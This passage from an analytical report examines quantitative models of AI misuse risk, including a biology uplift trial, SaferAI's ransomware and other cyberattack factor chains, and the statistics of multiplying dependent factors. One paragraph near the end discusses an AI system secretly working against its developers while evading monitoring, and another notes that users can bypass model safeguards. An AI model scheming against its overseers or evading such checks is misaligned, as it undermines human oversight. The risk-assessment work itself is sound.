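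Only three of the five tasks belong to the core sequence, so an analyst who treats all five as a chain multiplies too many factors. Five factors of 1.4 would make success about 5.4 times as likely with AI, while three would make it 2.7 times as likely. The ends of the interval give a range of 0.2 to 123 times when multiplied across all five tasks. The success rate also can't rise 1.4 times on every task, since 78% of the internet group already passed the pipetting test and 1.4 times that is more than 100%.

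The 1.4 is also an average over all participants, whereas estimating a chain of steps requires the success rate at each step among people who passed the earlier ones. If success at one task had no bearing on success at another, the expected share of people completing all three core tasks would be the product of the three rates, which is 1.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, or one or two people per group. In fact, five people without AI and four with it completed all three, so the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

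The AI group's advantage in producing virus did not carry over to completing all three core tasks. In the internet group, nine people produced virus, and five of them (56%) also completed the other two tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced virus, but only four of them (29%) completed the others. The share who produced virus was 1.54 times as high with AI, but the share of those who also completed the rest was only 0.51 times as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 0.79 in the table. AI may have helped weaker participants produce virus even though they could not assemble the DNA, which was possible because the organisers supplied the DNA for virus production. With so few people, the pattern could equally be due to chance. In either case, the result for all three tasks does not support a fivefold gain, and completing all three is closer to what an attacker would have to do than producing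 virus alone.

### Using the result in a factor chain

The trial is relevant to one factor in Righetti's model, laboratory success, and most directly to his 1% estimate for STEM graduates without AI. The trial's 6.6% should not simply replace that estimate, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and chose an easier virus.

Estimating the harm also requires applying AI's effect at one baseline to another, and there is more than one way to do this. The table below changes only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates and keeps Righetti's other central values.

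| Assumed effect of AI | Laboratory success, STEM graduates | Yearly probability of an epidemic, all groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.17% |
| 1.32 times, the model's estimate for the core tasks | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| 2.35 times, the top of that estimate's range | 2.35% | 0.23% |
| 6.9 points more, the top of the range for the measured difference | 7.9% | 0.45% |
| 10 points more, Righetti's threshold | 11% | 0.57% |

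An analyst who carries over the most optimistic ratio for AI gets about half the total risk of one who carries over the most optimistic difference in percentage points. The ratio seems the better choice for a harder task. Adding 6.9 points to a success rate of 1% would mean that AI makes success almost eight times as likely, which is far above the model's range for the tasks Hong and colleagues tested. But nobody has tested whether the ratio or the difference stays the same on harder tasks.

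The other factors must be estimated from different evidence. The participants had no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or whether AI would encourage more people to try. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, so the trial provides no estimate of operational success.

The trial also doesn't measure how many attackers would persist. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti assumes that many attackers would give up sooner. The trial's success rates therefore apply to people who keep going, and would overestimate success among everyone who starts. If AI sped up the whole process, more attackers might finish before giving up. AI users did succeed at cell culture about six days sooner on average, but Hong and colleagues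 found no significant time saving on the other core tasks or on the full sequence.

### What the experts had expected

The trial's results can also be used to check experts' estimates of success. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main outcome. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the trial found no difference. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists alone to estimate this factor.

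Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median was 0.7%.

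So a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecasters' estimate of the risk. Righetti's model gives a similar result. Multiplying laboratory success by five for STEM graduates alone raises the yearly probability of an epidemic only from 0.17% to 0.33%, because the risk from the other two groups does not change. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the forecasters also considered accidents and attackers that Righetti leaves out.

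### Problems with uplift trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials, in biology and other fields. They grouped the difficulties of such trials under nine headings and matched them with remedies, most of which the interviewees had suggested. Active Site's trial illustrates nearly all of these difficulties.

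| Problem | In Active Site's trial | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to harm | One route, in separate and simplified tasks | Shared libraries of tasks; scores for intermediate steps |
| The right comparison group is unclear | Internet access with AI tools blocked | Agreed conventions for choosing and describing comparison groups |
| Researchers cannot recruit the people they care about | Mostly undergraduates | Natural experiments during staggered product launches; statistical adjustment |
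| Skill with AI varies and improves over time | A four-hour course for everyone | Measuring skill beforehand; training; balancing the groups |
| The model changes during the trial | Two new models arrived partway through | Fixed versions, guaranteed by the developer |
| The comparison group gets help from AI | Four people admitted using it | Monitoring; separate rooms; an amnesty for people who own up |
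| Participants know whether they have AI | They knew, but the assessors did not | Blinding the assessors; statistical checks |
| Secrecy keeps methods out of reports | Methods and analysis code are public | Fuller reports for readers with security clearance or similar access |
| Results go out of date | All the models date from 2025 or earlier | Stating clearly which model, people and comparison a result applies to |

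Paskov and colleagues consider only one of these, the changing model, to be specific to language models. One researcher told them that a model had begun refusing more requests during preparations for a study, though its name hadn't changed. Active Site's trial gave everyone in the AI group access to GPT-5 at the same time, and later did the same with Claude Opus 4.1. That keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but the result describes a changing mixture of models. Fixing the version would solve this, but the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

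The comparison group should have no access to AI if the analyst wants to measure the total effect of AI assistance, and access to the best existing models if the analyst wants to measure the marginal risk of a new one. The small planning trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) took the second approach and gave its comparison group an existing model called Kimi K3. As existing models improve, each trial of this kind may show little uplift even while the total effect grows.

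Some of the remedies suit other subjects better than this one. Companies often release a product to some customers before others, which lets researchers compare office workers with and without it, but they can't compare bioterrorists that way. Better training for participants is more promising. A trial with untrained users measures how well novices use AI today, but a safety decision usually depends on how well they might use it after a few years of practice, and better training would help to separate the two.

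An organiser of Active Site's trial argues in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the field should repeat such trials about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during it. The organiser thinks later trials could be quicker and that finding skilled staff is a greater obstacle than finding money. Waiting for the next trial is acceptable only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is not possible with open-weight models.

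A limited search found no results from a later laboratory trial. Reflection, Beam's developer, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their earlier forecasts had been far too high, but Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

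## Nine cyberattack models built on benchmark scores

Benchmark scores cost far less to obtain than results from a trial like Active Site's, but somebody has to work out what a score implies for real attacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, describes to experts a task that an AI model can solve, then asks them how often attackers with such a model would attack, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build factor chains for nine kinds of cyberattack and expresses expected harm in dollars per year.

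### A pilot on one factor

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single success probability. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a gang that uses tailored emails to get into a large American company, and asked how likely the gang would then be to create and install working malware. Forecasters in another study had put that probability at 25% without AI.

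The experts based their answers on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The benchmark measures each exercise's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts supposed it was the hardest exercise the gang's AI model could solve and estimated the gang's chances again.

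The models of the time reliably solved exercises that took people up to about half an hour. The experts thought the gang would succeed 30–35% of the time with such a model, and 40–65% of the time with one that could solve even the hardest exercises. If nothing else changed, expected harm from the scenario would rise by 20–40% with the first model and by 60–160% with the second.

The panel was very small. Of twenty people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of those for misreading what was asked, leaving five complete sets of answers. The experts had 15 minutes for each exercise. They saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that the ordering had tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

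They also worked in two groups, which interpreted a solved exercise differently. For an exercise that had taken the best human team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. The first group reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that could solve the exercise would help them a lot. The second thought that competition exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Discussion may have widened the gap, since one member of the first group went from 40% before it to 55% afterwards. More exercises of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, including uplift trials.

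### Choosing nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues' full method has six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into factors, estimates what each factor would be without AI, picks indicators of AI ability such as benchmarks, asks experts how each factor would change at each indicator level, and combines the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

For the cyber models, SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to change with AI. The attacker levels come from a RAND scale that runs from amateurs to the best state agencies.

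| Attackers | Targets | Method |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks | Email fraud with altered invoices |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
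| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Large firms | Ransomware |
| State-level hacking units | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| State-level hacking units | A major electricity company | Sabotage |
| The top unit of a leading state | A defence contractor | Espionage |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that analysts can see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets. The list leaves out self-spreading computer worms, which need a different kind of model. It also leaves out attacks that nobody carries out today. The number of actors without AI is zero for these attacks, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so experts would have to guess the number of new attackers directly.

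### A ransomware gang and a small firm

Nine human experts estimated all the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. The gangs break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, then copy the firm's files and encrypt the originals. They demand payment both to unlock the files and to keep them from being published.

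Nobody counts such gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number from a larger group. They assume that the three leading operators have 150 clients each and five smaller ones have 50 each, for a total of 700 clients. They assume about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. Of those gangs, 40% attack firms of the right size, 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt files, and 29% of the rest get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a 90% range of 1 to 40. The share that both steal and encrypt files is especially uncertain, because the published figures run from 30% to 96% and partly measure different things. If that share were 90% instead of 40%, there would be about 21 gangs.

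Three rough calculations give the number of attacks each gang attempts per year:

- An attempt takes 4.25 working days on average, since half fail after one day, a quarter fail after five and a quarter take ten. Six people working full time could manage six attempts a week. Allowing for delays and coordination, Murray and colleagues halve this to three, or about 150 a year.
- Records of victims suggest three to four successful attacks per criminal per year. If 10% of attempts succeed, a gang of ten makes about 350.
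- A gang that needs one ransom a month to keep going would have to make about 400 attempts, if 10% succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay.

The final estimate is 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The last two calculations depend on the success probability. If 20% of attempts succeeded, both results would halve, so the estimates of attempt rate and success probability are not really separate. The simulation still treats the factors as independent, an assumption critics dispute.

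To estimate the success probability, SaferAI breaks the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods grouped into 14 "tactics". SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, which leaves 11 here. Attackers already complete several of these at least 85% of the time, so the experts did not estimate them. The table gives the remaining factors, with some of the arguments the human experts made about AI.

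| Factor | Without AI | For a large effect of AI | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | New gangs could start with old, freely available ransomware | Operators only take clients they trust, and one required a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | AI speeds up the technical work that takes longest | More attacks attract more attention |
| Getting into the network | 60% | The harder benchmark tasks involve finding flaws of this kind | The easier tasks would hardly help |
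| Running malicious software | 50% | The weaker gangs would improve | Established gangs already have the skill |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | Most small firms configure their defences badly | Success depends mainly on the victim's security |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | An AI capable of the earlier steps would rarely fail here | Some victims have good backups or detection |
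| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasively | Company policy decides, and police negotiators are better |
| Damage per success | Average ransom of about $100,000, plus recovery | Attackers could make nastier threats and do more damage | Gangs already demand what a firm can afford |

Multiplying the five technical probabilities gives about 11%, close to the 10% that Murray and colleagues use elsewhere. At that rate, ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would succeed technically about 220 times, and about 66 victims would pay a total of about $6.6 million. Victims would also have recovery costs, whether or not they paid. Ransomware groups claim 600 to 800 victims a month, so the scenario covers only 2–3% of the total. Estimating an AI model's effect on all cybercrime would take many more scenarios.

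### From a benchmark score to a factor

SaferAI considered more than twenty cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used an AI model to grade the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Experts estimated some factors from Cybench tasks and others from BountyBench tasks. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so to estimate the chance that a victim pays, the experts had to infer how well an AI model can negotiate from how well it can solve technical problems. They disagreed more about this probability than about most of the others.

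Each expert considered five tasks per benchmark. For every combination of factor and task, they assumed that the gang had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve all tasks up to and including that one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors (counting ransom and recovery costs separately) and five tasks, that made 50 sets of estimates per round. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and made all their estimates again.

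These answers form a lookup table, so an analyst can enter a new model's score without asking the experts again. The analyst must first convert the score into the hardest task the model can solve, but real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues found was for OpenAI's o3, which detected five flaws. On SaferAI's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113, the analysts treat o3 as if it could solve tasks 1 to 14. It actually solved two of those and three much harder ones. They admit that the procedure is imperfect, and nobody has shown that a model with o3's uneven record helps attackers as much as one that could solve tasks 1 to 14.

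The lookup introduces further errors because the human experts considered only some of the tasks. To represent o3's level in the experts' estimates, SaferAI used a task that it numbers 16 in one place and 13 in another. If 16 is correct, the task is above the level assigned to o3, and the next easier task the experts considered is number 3.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the leading score on Cybench, solving 55% of the 37 exercises it attempted. SaferAI counted the exercises the model had not attempted as failures and treated it as able to solve roughly the easier half of the benchmark.

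These scores date from 2025, well before models such as OpenAI's Astra. SaferAI also calculated results for an AI that had "saturated" both benchmarks, meaning it could reliably solve every task. Those results are probably now the better guide to the strongest models. But the lookup table goes no higher, and the benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that solves every task from a more dangerous successor.

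### From estimates to a total

SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, with its peak at the best guess. For a probability, the distribution runs from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as the number of gangs, it runs from a lowest value *a* to a highest value *b*, and its mean is

mean = (a + 4 × peak + b) / 6

The mean of an estimate can be well above its most likely value. In the estimate without AI, the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the 95th percentile is 40. A distribution from 0 to 70 fits those two values closely and has a mean of about 18. A similar fit gives a mean of about 260 attempts per gang. Using these means instead of the most likely values raises the expected number of attempts from 2,000 to about 4,800 a year, and expected ransom payments from $6.6 million to about $16 million.

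Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation draws all its values from one expert, picked at random. An expert who expects AI to have a large effect on every factor therefore produces a very high total. Drawing each factor from a different expert would average out much of the disagreement between experts.

The simulation assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders do not respond. Murray and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that determined users could still bypass leading models' safeguards. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that attackers obtain unrestricted access. They leave out defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt it faster.

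### Where the models find uplift

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI at the 2025 level, most for email fraud by amateurs. Estimated risk was significantly higher still with AI that had saturated both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider the comparisons more useful.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. AI models standing in for experts made these estimates, and their stated rationale was that current tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from how the simulation handles ranges, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline estimates. For example, if an expert in the small-firm scenario thought AI would make no difference and left the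 most likely number of gangs at 10, but gave a symmetrical range around it, the mean would drop from about 18 to 10 and expected harm would fall by almost half. A decrease in these cyberattack models is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

To divide the uplift among the factors, SaferAI uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that credits each factor with its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could change. It applies them to the logarithm of expected harm. In a product, each factor's contribution is then just the logarithm of its own multiplier, whatever the order:

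share of factor i = ln(mᵢ) / Σⱼ |ln(mⱼ)|

where m is the factor's mean with AI divided by its mean without AI. In the invented example from the start, where success probability rose 1.5-fold and the other three factors 1.2-fold, success probability accounts for 43% of the uplift and each of the others for 19%. That would assign about $68 million of the $159 million in added harm to success probability and about $30 million to each other factor. The method settles how to divide the part that appears only when the factors change together, but it does so by convention.

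None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios. The same factor could account for most of the change in one scenario and reduce expected harm in another. Attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would increase the risk of detection and require infrastructure that attackers would lack. In the scenario of ransomware against large firms, success probability rose but expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI would slightly reduce ransoms.

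Of MITRE's 14 tactics, AI helped most overall with getting into the network, running malicious software, and the final step of encrypting or disrupting systems. It also helped more with gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network than with most other tactics. The pattern varied between scenarios. Getting into the network was among the tactics AI helped most in many of them, but its estimated chance of success fell in some.

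The paired scenarios gave little sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to move from small firms to large ones. The number of gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew faster for the larger company, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for the smaller one.

### Human and simulated experts

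SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios because people who know both AI and cybersecurity are hard to find and a panel takes weeks or months to run. It had approached 43 such people and recruited nine. For the simulation, it instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that set the 2025 level on Cybench, to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a defender of company networks. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

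Both human and simulated experts estimated the small-firm scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of gangs, attempts and damage, their total would be an eighth as large. In some settings, the human experts' estimate of the uplift in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

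The human estimates may be no better. They varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, and the variation for quantities grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. A few very high estimates also pulled the average up so far that more than three quarters of the simulated totals were below it. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every task.

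The experts also did not all give wider ranges when they were further from the group average. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and their distance from that average. It was 0.38 on average and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from their colleagues without being any less sure of themselves.

The simulated experts sometimes made a different mistake, predicting less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although SaferAI had told them that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one model played all five roles and so their opinions weren't independent. No records link benchmark scores to actual losses, so nobody can yet say which panel is more accurate. If the human experts are right about quantities, the totals for the other eight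 scenarios are probably too low.

### Measuring cost instead of success

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. As Murray and colleagues describe it, they used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks and divided each attack into stages. Experts then identified the "bottlenecks", the steps that consume at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack, and the researchers measured how far AI reduces the resources those steps require.

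Measuring the time a step takes can reveal an effect that SaferAI's success probabilities miss. If attackers complete a step 95% of the time but need four days for it, SaferAI does not estimate any uplift in its success probability, while Rodriguez and colleagues would probably count it as a bottleneck. Any time saved on that step should be counted in the attempt rate. In the ransomware scenario, halving the work per attempt would raise a gang's capacity from 150 attempts a year to 300, even if the gang became no more skilful. The gang might not attack twice as often, though, because the experts thought that fear of detection also limits the number of attacks.

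Conversely, most attacks can fail at a step that is cheap to carry out. Sending a ransom demand costs little, but 70% of victims refuse to pay. A ranking by cost could overlook that step, while a model of success probabilities would rank it first. Estimating expected harm also requires converting cost savings into attempts, successes and damage.

### Tests closer to a whole attack

SaferAI's experts disagreed partly because benchmark tasks bear little resemblance to attacks. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses these ranges to see how far a model can get through a multi-step network attack.

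A cyber range would help most with estimating success probability. A benchmark shows whether a model can solve separate tasks, but experts must guess how often it could complete them in sequence. On a range, a model must deal with the consequences of its earlier actions, so testers can measure how often it completes each step after completing the previous ones. Those are the probabilities that a factor chain multiplies. Recording the time taken and the computing cost would also give some evidence about the attempt rate. Using a range would partly address the objection of experts in the pilot who considered competition exercises too tidy.

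The results would still need adjusting. A criminal gang using a model may do better than the model working alone on a range, because people correct its mistakes, or worse, because they use it badly. A range with no active defenders would also overstate the chances of success against a firm that watches its network. Measuring how much a model helps attackers would require an uplift trial, which Murray and colleagues consider impossible to run realistically for groups such as state espionage units. They also argue that benchmarks let experts estimate the effect of scores no model has yet reached, whereas a trial can only measure existing systems.

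Other factors depend on people and institutions that cyber ranges don't include. Police investigations, insurance claims and records of ransom payments are better sources for estimating how many new gangs would form, whether operators would trust them and how many victims would pay. These sources are incomplete because criminals don't publish their failures and many firms keep attacks secret to protect their reputations.

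## The dispute over multiplying factors that depend on each other

SaferAI's cyber models multiply their factors as though these were independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. For two uncertain factors X and Y, the exact rule is

mean(X × Y) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + cov(X, Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive if the factors tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Multiplying the averages leaves this term out, so the total is right only if the covariance is close to zero.

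In 2026, a critic on the online forum LessWrong objected to SaferAI's approach. He was probably Fabien Roger, who works on AI safety, though the replies call him only Fabien. He suspected that analysts learn little by multiplying factors that depend on each other and would do better to ask experts directly how much damage an AI model will cause. Jakub Krys, replying for SaferAI, agreed that assuming independence is a limitation but defended asking experts narrower questions. How much the assumption matters depends on why the factors move together. The same people may be good at every step of an attack, one mistaken belief may distort several estimates, or the results of past attacks may change later ones.

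### Skill that helps at every step

Suppose an attack has two stages. Half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average pass rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But skilled attackers complete both stages 81% of the time and unskilled attackers 1% of the time, so the true rate is 41%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because nine out of ten attackers who pass the first stage are skilled, so 82% of those who pass it also pass the second.

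The error grows with the number of stages. With five stages, multiplying the averages gives 3%, while the true rate is 30%. With ten, the figures are 0.1% and 17%. The pattern was milder in Active Site's laboratory trial, where more people completed all three core tasks than multiplying the separate success rates would have predicted.

Ignoring differences in skill can also exaggerate uplift. If AI raises unskilled attackers' chance of passing each stage from 10% to 50%, the average pass rate becomes 70% and the product of the averages almost doubles, from 25% to 49%. The true success rate rises by less than a third, from 41% to 53%, because most successes come from skilled attackers, whom the AI doesn't help. The analyst would underestimate the baseline and overestimate the effect of AI. If AI instead helped only skilled attackers, raising their chance from 90% to 100%, the product would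 rise by about 5 percentage points and the true rate by 9.5 percentage points, so the analyst would underestimate the increase.

Righetti's comparison to surgery has the same problem. The 65% chance of completing 14 steps at a 3% error rate is 0.97¹⁴, which is correct only if the mistakes are independent. He notes that this assumption biases the result downwards. A surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably better than average, and so is more likely than average to succeed the eleventh time.

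An average error rate of 3% per step is compatible with a wide range of success rates. If 90% of surgeons make a mistake at 1% of steps and the other 10% at 21% of steps, about 79% of procedures go perfectly. If 3% of surgeons fail at every step and the rest never fail, 97% of procedures go perfectly. The lowest possible figure is 58%, which occurs if no procedure contains more than one mistake.

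The assumption of independence matters far more for novices, who fail more often. Fourteen independent steps with a 50% pass rate give an overall success rate of 0.006%. If half the novices pass each step 90% of the time and the other half pass it 10% of the time, the average pass rate per step is still 50%, but the overall success rate is 11%. This may partly explain why Righetti's comparisons with other skilled work suggested a success rate of only 0.02% for STEM graduates, while his survey suggested 1%.

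His estimate of operational success raises the same question. In one rough calculation, he considers four challenges, such as acquiring materials and avoiding the police, and gives each a 30% failure rate, which is the rate a reliability engineering method uses for unfamiliar, complex tasks. The overall success rate is 24% if the four challenges are independent, but it would be 70% if the same 30% of people failed at all four.

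### How Righetti links the laboratory to the outside world

Experts and superforecasters who read a draft of Righetti's report pointed out that laboratory and operational success may be strongly correlated. He therefore estimates operational success only among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory:

P(both) = P(laboratory) × P(operational | laboratory)

This equation is exact however closely the two are related, so the difficulty is in estimating the last term. Righetti adjusted the figure by judgement rather than using a formal correlation parameter, because he wanted to keep the model simple. In the text of his report, he raises the figure for novices from about 20% to 50%. He adds that no adjustment would be needed if laboratory success were mostly luck.

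A small talented minority is enough to justify Righetti's increase in the chance of operational success from 20% to 50%. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 graduates are talented, and they succeed in the laboratory 30% of the time and operationally 70% of the time. The other 98,000 succeed 0.4% and 19% of the time. About 1% of all the graduates would succeed in the laboratory and 20% would succeed operationally, close to Righetti's starting figures. But 600 of the 992 people who succeed in the laboratory would be talented, so about half of the 992 would also succeed operationally.

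The same population also shows how much AI could change the last term. If AI adds 10 percentage points to everyone's laboratory success rate but doesn't help with planning, the number who succeed in the laboratory rises elevenfold, to 10,992. Most of those added are not talented, so the operational success rate among those who pass the laboratory stage falls from 50% to 23%, and the number who succeed at both rises only fivefold. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out this fall. In this example, that help would have to more than double the operational success rate to offset the fall.

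Ability may also affect who tries. Righetti allows for this between groups by giving PhDs the highest attempt rate, but applies the same rate to everyone within a group. If STEM graduates who could make a virus were three times as likely to try as those who could not, and the average rate stayed the same, the risk from that group without AI would be almost three times his figure. He suggests that later work could link ability and attempt rate in a formal model.

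### One mistaken belief, several wrong factors

Factors can depend on each other even if all attackers are alike, because the analyst doesn't know the true values. An analyst who underestimates how well criminals use AI will probably also underestimate the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage.

Suppose an analyst's median estimates are ten successful attacks a year and $1 million of damage from each. The analyst's uncertainty about each factor is lognormal, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1.5. The analyst is therefore 90% sure that each true value lies between a twelfth of its median and twelve times its median. If the factors are independent, the median harm is $10 million a year and the mean is about $95 million. If their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the median is still $10 million but the mean is about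 $292 million, roughly three times as high.

The general formula for the ratio of the two means is

mean with correlation / mean without = exp(ρ × σ₁ × σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms. In this example, that is exp(0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 3.08. The next table gives the ratio for other cases in which both factors have the same spread.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 90% range, as a multiple of the median | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
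|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 to 2.3 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.19 to 5.2 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.085 to 12 | 0.32 | 1.76 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 0.037 to 27 | 0.14 | 2.72 | 7.39 |

Correlation between factors matters a great deal when experts know them only to within a factor of ten or more, but hardly at all when they know them to within a factor of two. Righetti's model has several factors this uncertain, including laboratory success and the attempt rate among STEM graduates. If making a virus is easier than he thinks, his estimates of both could be too low, since more people would succeed and more might try because their odds were better. If both factors are treated as roughly lognormal, a correlation of 0.5 between them would multiply the mean risk from STEM graduates by about 2.2.

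Roger describes a similar problem in another part of AI safety. Developers may rely on two defences: training an AI system not to work secretly against them, and monitoring it in case it does. Roger argues that if a system works against them despite its training, it is probably more capable and subtle than they thought, and they have probably misunderstood something about how they trained it. Both make the monitoring more likely to fail too. Multiplying the two failure probabilities as though they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

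SaferAI's simulation captures some of this dependence because each run takes all its values from a single expert. But it leaves out the chance that this expert is wrong about several factors for the same reason.

### Copulas

Krys mentions that SaferAI could model such links with *copulas*, functions that tie separate probability distributions together. For two factors, a copula C gives the probability that both lie at or below chosen values:

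P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) is the probability that Y is at most y. The copula leaves the experts' ranges for each factor unchanged and adds only the relationship between the factors.

In a common version, the computer draws a pair of correlated numbers from two bell curves and converts each into a percentile. It then looks up those percentiles in the experts' distributions. When the number of attacks is at its 95th percentile in a run, the damage per attack is usually above its median.

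However, someone has to supply the correlations that a copula needs. Krys explains that SaferAI left copulas out because the extra parameters would further burden the experts, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. The burden would be considerable, because the ten factors that the human experts estimated for ransomware make 45 pairs, and most people find a correlation harder to judge than a probability.

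But leaving the correlations out has the same effect as setting all 45 to zero, and for some pairs zero is a poor guess. An analyst can check whether this matters without a full set of expert estimates, by rerunning the simulation with correlations of 0.25 and 0.5 between the most uncertain factors and seeing how much the total changes. The experts could then concentrate on the few pairs that change it most.

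### Attacks that change later attacks

The critic's main examples concern how people respond to attacks. If an attack is very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if firms lose too much money, they will improve their defences. Both effects link the success probability and the consequence to the number of attacks that follow.

In the ransomware scenario, ten gangs collect about $6.6 million a year without AI. Suppose AI doubles the technical success rate. A fixed chain gives $13.2 million. If the higher profits attract five more gangs, the total rises to $19.8 million. If firms then respond by cutting the success rate by a third, the total falls back to $13.2 million, and some of the gangs may leave. The fixed chain's estimate is a third too low after the new gangs arrive, but happens to be right after firms respond. With other assumptions about how strongly gangs and firms react,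 the final total could be well above or below that estimate.

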